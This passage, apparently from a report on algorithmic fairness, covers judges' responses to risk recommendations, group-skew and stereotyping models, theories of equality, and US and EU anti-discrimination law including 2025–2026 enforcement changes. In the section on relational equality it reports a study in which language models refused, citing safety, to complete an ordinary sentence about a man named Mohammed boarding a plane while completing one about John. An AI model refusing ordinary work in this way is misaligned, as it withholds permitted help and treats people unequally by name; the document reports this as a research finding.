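These figures are not broken down by race, but they show how large a gap could arise. Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining 30% of group A and 30% of group B, and judges reject 12% of release recommendations for both. If judges reject 64% of detention recommendations for group A and 44% for group B, they will detain 19% of group A and 25% of group B, even though the algorithm recommended detention at the same rate for both.

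Recommendations also influence judges beyond the effect of the score itself. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges risking less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the same decision. A cut-off that turns scores into recommendations could therefore lead to different decisions for two defendants with almost the same score.

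Hiding group membership from a score can backfire when the person using it holds a mistaken belief about the groups. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows this with a simple model. Suppose an official believes that group B's average need is ten points below group A's, though the two are actually equal. A score based on both groups together may lead the official to revise both estimates by the same amount, which leaves the ten-point difference unchanged. Separate group averages would show that the belief is wrong.

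They also ran an experiment in which people estimated how well others had done on a maths test. Participants who saw averages for men and women combined rated women lower than men, although women had done better. Among those who saw separate averages, the difference between ratings of men and women was indistinguishable from zero. The results are preliminary, and participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to maths scores among women, rather than believing that women are generally worse at maths.

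A score can also reduce disparities in practice. In a field experiment on child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) compared decisions made with and without a tool that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Workers could ignore the tool. Access to it reduced racial disparities among children with low risk scores. The experiment also measured harm to the children and found no significant increase from reducing the disparity in workers' decisions to investigate.

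## When a difference in representation is unfair treatment

A probe can show that the housing agency's model encodes race, and steering or editing experiments can show that the model uses it. Establishing that the agency has treated anyone unfairly requires a moral or legal argument beyond these results, because using group membership is justified in some settings but not in others.

### Helpful and prejudiced uses of the same information

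A model that diagnoses anaemia can serve both men and women better if it encodes sex and uses it. Doctors diagnose anaemia from the concentration of haemoglobin in the blood. The World Health Organization's usual threshold is 130 grams per litre for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant, so a reading of 125 indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman. A model with no information about sex would have to apply one threshold to everyone. At 130 it would flag many healthy women, and at 120 it would miss some anaemic men.

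Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on its managers' past decisions, and the managers often rejected qualified women. Information about applicants' sex helps the model predict those decisions, but only because the managers were prejudiced. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

Accuracy does not distinguish the two cases, since hiding sex would make both models fit their records less well. They differ because a rejection depends partly on the manager's judgement, while a patient has anaemia whatever the doctor thinks. Even the medical case is open to dispute. Some doctors have argued that the threshold for women is too low because many of the women whose blood researchers used to set it were short of iron. If they are right, a model that uses sex in this way continues a long-standing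 failure to treat women who have too little iron.

### People as they are, as recorded and as decided on

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) offers a precise way to state such disputes. It describes a decision as a passage through three spaces, each a set of people with a distance between every two of them. The construct space, which nobody can observe directly, contains people as they really are in the respects that matter for the task. The observed space contains what is recorded about them, and the decision space contains the decisions made about them. A college might care about perseverance, record the result of a questionnaire, and then admit or reject the applicant. In the voucher example, X belongs to the observed space and H to the decision space.

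Records can blur everyone's abilities, or they can shift one group relative to another. Group skew compares the two kinds of distortion:

group skew = change in the distance between groups ÷ average change in the distances within groups.

Friedler and colleagues measure the distance between groups with the Wasserstein distance. To compare whole spaces, they use the related Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which pairs up the points in two spaces so that the distances between points change as little as possible from one space to the other. For two groups of two people each, the calculation reduces to subtraction.

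Suppose a college has four applicants and two places. The table shows their recorded scores and two possibilities for their true ability.

| Applicant | Recorded score | True ability if the records are nearly accurate | True ability if the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A2 | 82 | 81 | 80 |
| B1 | 34 | 34 | 60 |
| B2 | 52 | 53 | 80 |

In the records, the members of group A are 26 and 30 points ahead of their counterparts in group B, so the distance between the groups is 28. If the records are nearly accurate, the true distance is 27, and recording changed it by 1. Recording also changed the gap within each group by 1, so the group skew, which is the ratio of the two changes, is 1. If the groups are in fact equal, the true distance is 0, and recording changed it by 28 but changed the gap within each group by 2, so the group skew is 14.

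Friedler and colleagues use "structural bias" to mean a high skew between people and their records, and "direct discrimination" to mean a high skew between records and decisions. Direct discrimination has a different meaning in law. They call the whole process non-discriminatory if the skew between people and decisions is low.

The measure has two weaknesses. It uses distances, which have no direction, so records that overstated group B's ability could produce the same skew as records that understated it. Careless record-keeping can also lower the skew. If the gap within each group had changed by 28 points instead of 2, the skew would be 1, although the records would still have moved the groups 28 points apart.

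### Two assumptions about one gap

If the college admits the two applicants with the highest scores, it takes both members of group A and nobody from group B. Whether this is fair depends on which column of the table is correct.

Friedler and colleagues call the assumption that the records are close to the truth "what you see is what you get". If it holds, the college admitted the two most able applicants, and taking the top scorer from each group would have meant rejecting A1, whose ability is 60, in favour of B2, whose ability is 53. The opposite assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true ability. In that case, taking the top scorer from each group would have admitted the two most able applicants, because B2's ability is 80 and the college rejected B2 in favour of A1.

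Friedler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A rule that gives groups similar decisions keeps the overall skew low if the groups have equal underlying ability, but it can discriminate against the more able group if they don't. A rule that treats people with similar records alike is fair if the records are accurate, but it carries any bias in the records into the decisions.

The college cannot tell from the records which assumption is true, because both columns of true abilities lead to the same four scores. Adding more applicants would not help, since it would only make estimates of the recorded scores more precise. The college could follow its students and compare their grades, but Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, points out that racism or sexism at the college could lower the grades of the same students whose test scores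 understated their ability.

Other evidence can still make one assumption more plausible. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US admissions test, work differently for African American students. In the health-care case, the researchers could compare predicted cost with patients' chronic conditions. Such evidence relies on another measure that people have reason to trust, and it may also show that both assumptions are partly wrong, for example if the groups differ by 10 points but the records show a difference of 28.

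Part of the choice is moral, and measurement can't settle it. A college might accept that group B's applicants are less well prepared, but blame their schools and decide not to hold the difference against the applicants. Friedler and colleagues treat this as another form of "we're all equal", because it leads to the same mathematics. Binns gives an example in which a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. The college could then treat an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to one from the other group who scored 1600. If it concluded instead that the gap came from the applicants' own choices, it would compare the scores without adjustment. Binns argues that many apparent conflicts between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups are disagreements about such assumptions.

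Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object that the construct space is unknowable and that introducing it only causes confusion. Decision-makers may want to predict something specific, such as whether a borrower will default, rather than an abstract quality such as creditworthiness. Poe and El Mestari also want researchers to be open about how much accuracy is lost when decisions are made equal across groups with different base rates.

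The objection works well for a lender that cares only about repayment, but less well for a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients and uses a model that predicts cost. The difference between what the hospital cares about and what it records explains the error, and illness can be known.

### Stereotyping as a distortion of the records

Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, use the same framework to define two forms of stereotyping and trace their effects on later decisions. In the exemplar model, people see every member of a group as closer than they really are to one member, the exemplar:

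perceived position = (1 − α) × true position + α × exemplar's position.

If α is 0, there is no stereotyping. If α is 1, everyone in the group looks identical to the exemplar.

Suppose two groups each have three applicants, with abilities of 40, 60 and 80, and the person compiling the records stereotypes group B with an α of 0.5, using its weakest member as the exemplar. Group B's recorded scores are then 40, 50 and 60. A college with a cut-off of 70 admits the best applicant from group A and nobody from group B.

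An average exemplar can cause similar harm. If the exemplar is the member with an ability of 60, group B's scores become 50, 60 and 70. Both groups have the same mean score, but a cut-off of 75 still admits one applicant from group A and none from group B. The stereotype is only that members of group B are much alike, and it harms the strongest of them.

The representativeness model, which Abbasi and colleagues take from work in economics, concerns exaggerated frequencies. A trait's representativeness, R, is its frequency in the stereotyped group divided by its frequency among everyone else. People perceive the trait's frequency as

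true frequency × R^ρ ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the alternatives),

where a larger ρ means stronger stereotyping. Suppose 60% of a group is good at maths, compared with 40% of other people. R is then 1.5 for being good at maths and 0.67 for not being good at it. If ρ is 2, the products are 1.35 and 0.18, so the perceived frequency is 1.35/1.53, or 88%. The stereotype starts from a real difference of 20 percentage points and turns it into one of 48.

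Abbasi and colleagues tested both models on synthetic data. In one test, they trained a classifier to choose people for job interviews and exaggerated the link between being Asian and being good at maths. The classifier selected more Asian candidates and the same number of others. In another, they moved the data for one group's members closer to that of the lowest-scoring person and fitted a linear regression. The group's predicted scores fell steadily as α increased, but the regression's coefficients stayed roughly the same. The distortion was in the data, so someone who inspected only the regression's formula would have found nothing wrong.

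They also tried to undo the stereotyping by assuming that the stereotyped group originally resembled the majority. This removed most of the distortion in their data, but they acknowledge that this "we're all equal" assumption is sometimes false. The correction would itself distort the records where groups do differ, as men and women do in average height. Experiments on people support the representativeness model, but nobody had tested the exemplar model on people. The study therefore shows how stereotyped records can lead to unequal allocation, but not how often they do.

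### Whether a wrong requires an unequal outcome

*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust treatment. By these definitions, a justified layoff is a harm but not a wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a company's algorithm rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a protected group. This wrongs the applicant without harming them, because they dislike the company and happily take a job elsewhere.

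Diberardino and colleagues also note that an earthquake can harm people but cannot wrong them, whereas shoddy construction can be a wrong. By the same reasoning, if a model's representation leads to a wrong, those who built or deployed the model are responsible.

On distributive views of equality, a representational gap matters through its effects on who gets goods such as jobs, money and opportunities. In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, Kong (2025) says that most research on fairness in machine learning relies on some version of this idea, usually equality of opportunity. A narrow version requires only that similarly qualified people have similar chances, which Kong links to calibration. A broader version also requires that groups bear the burden of errors equally. The voucher agency's scores would satisfy the narrow version but not the broader one, because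 the agency more often misses people in need in group B.

Kong mainly objects that distributive views cannot explain what is wrong with demeaning a group when nobody loses a resource, as with the housing agency's chatbot. A defender could reply that respect is also a good, which the chatbot distributes unequally. Kong answers that respect and standing are relations between people and so cannot be divided up. If someone asks why respect should be equal, the answer is that people are moral equals, which is the starting point of the rival relational view.

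The comparison between respect and a cake is not decisive, because opportunity cannot be divided into slices either, and distributive theories handle it well enough. Kong's point about the reason for equal respect is stronger. A chatbot could insult both groups equally and still fail to treat members of either group as equals.

Relational views concern how people stand towards one another. Kong draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who objects to social hierarchies in which some groups are less esteemed than others, have their interests ignored, or live under others' unaccountable power. On this view, a stereotype can wrong people by lowering others' esteem for their group, and a system that fails to recognise a group can wrong its members by treating their needs as unimportant. Both can happen even when groups receive equal shares of everything an auditor measures.

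Equalising the content of a model's output may not remove unfair treatment. Kong describes a study in which language models refused to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, citing safety, but readily completed one about John with a trip to Hawaii. The refusal contained nothing negative about Muslims, but the models still treated an ordinary sentence as dangerous because of a name.

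Kong argues that a stereotype can support a hierarchy whether or not it is accurate, for instance by suggesting that powerful jobs belong to men. This responds to the objection to relational views that a model seems to wrong nobody by picturing a chief executive as a man, since most chief executives are men. The argument explains why accuracy is not a complete defence, but on its own it would also count against a report on the shortage of women executives, which has to state the same fact and may weaken the hierarchy. A relational theorist therefore has to consider what a depiction does in its setting, which often requires evidence about how people respond to it.

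Kong concludes that relational and distributive equality are both fundamental. Some critics prefer a single principle and argue that relational equality can also cover unfair distributions. Kong replies that treating one problem as a by-product of another has led people to neglect it in practice, as when Marxists treated racism and sexism as side effects of class.

Neither view gives much reason to call encoding wrong in itself. A vector that affects no output doesn't change anyone's share of anything or express contempt to anyone. Some philosophers hold that people can wrong others merely by what they believe about them. To apply this to a model, they would have to show that its vectors amount to beliefs and that somebody is responsible for those beliefs.

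### Direct and indirect discrimination in law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact, the kind of liability behind the four-fifths rule, covers neutral practices that exclude one group more than another. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the theory to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co.

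Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k), a worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Other directives apply similar definitions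 to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, although some of them cover only employment.

Under EU law, direct discrimination does not require a hostile motive. In its 1990 Dekker judgment, the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for that reason. A model that relied on an equally close substitute for sex might therefore discriminate directly, even if sex was not one of its inputs. Relying on a looser substitute, such as a postcode, would more naturally count as indirect discrimination.

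Statistical accuracy is not always a defence. In the 2011 Test-Achats case, the court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. The anaemia model would probably be lawful, because a man and a woman with the same haemoglobin reading are not in a comparable medical situation.

A model that only encodes race probably does not discriminate, directly or indirectly, under American or European law. The legal definitions concern how someone treats a person or how a practice affects a group, not what a computer could infer. Title VII also forbids employers to classify applicants by race, but only in ways that deprive or tend to deprive people of opportunities. A successful probe could still help a claimant by showing how apparently neutral data reveal race, which would be a reason to test whether the model uses race in its decisions.

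Equal results for the groups would not necessarily protect an employer. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court explained that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer who treats a woman worse because of her sex cannot defend itself by showing that it treats women well overall. This matters for models such as GPT-5.4-mini, which changed some decisions when names changed, even though the changes nearly cancelled out between groups. A claimant would still have to connect those decisions to intentional treatment by the employer.

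### US enforcement since 2025

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they can. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* notes that an executive order generally does not change the law and that the courts have the final say. Most changes since then concern who will enforce the law, not what the statutes forbid.

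In employment, the EEOC told its investigators in September 2025 to close all pending charges based on disparate impact (Dorsey & Whitney, 2025). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. Under the opinion, a disparity would be treated only as a way to uncover intentional discrimination, and an employer would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose (CWC, *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines*, 2026). Later that month, the EEOC withdrew two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). But the opinion does not amend Title VII, and workers can still bring private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*,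 2026).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule in April 2026 that ends its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). By August, the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the Bureau's rule (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

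The federal housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to rescind its disparate-impact rules and leave the matter to the courts, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that HUD did not call disparate-impact claims invalid. The Supreme Court recognised these claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so rejected applicants could still try to bring one against the voucher agency.

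Programmes that receive federal money fall under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the Labor Department did the same in mid-2026. HR Dive notes that individuals have no right to sue for disparate impact under Title VI. If an agency drops its own rules, there may be nobody left to enforce the prohibition on disparate impact in the programmes it funds.

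### Whether removing group information is itself treatment by group

Developers who try to make a model's decisions more equal usually need to know which groups people belong to, at least during training. Poe and El Mestari argue that the law should therefore treat such corrections as affirmative action (called positive action in Europe), which may or may not be lawful. The Justice Department makes a related complaint that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race.

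The Supreme Court considered a related question in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court did not decide whether avoiding disparate impact in this way also violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Justice Scalia warned that it would eventually have to.

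A correction is most vulnerable to legal challenge when it changes an applicant's score because of their own group. Title VII explicitly forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard's admissions policy, a US college that added Binns's 100 points because of an applicant's race would almost certainly break the law, even if the estimate were correct.

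Other corrections apply the same calculation to everyone. The editing method that Karvonen and Marks tested moves every applicant's activations to the same midpoint along the race direction, without using the applicant's race as an input. This looks more like removing a biased question from an exam than adding points to some people's scores. Poe and El Mestari's argument is weaker here, but it still has some force because the developers used race to find the direction and may have chosen the edit to change how many people from each group succeed. Neither Ricci nor the rule against adjusting scores clearly settles such a case. The developers would probably be in a better position if they made the change before seeing real applicants' results and could show that the model had been using race.

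EU law gives governments more room for positive action. The Race Equality Directive lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. The European Court of Justice has limited positive action in sex discrimination cases. In Kalanke (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically gave equally qualified women priority for promotion, but in Marschall (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer also had to consider each male candidate's circumstances. An edit that applies identically to everyone seems easier to defend than an automatic bonus for one group, which could well fail the requirement to consider individual circumstances.

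European developers also need a legal basis for using sensitive data to look for bias. The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides one for high-risk systems, allowing providers to process data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when necessary to detect and correct bias.
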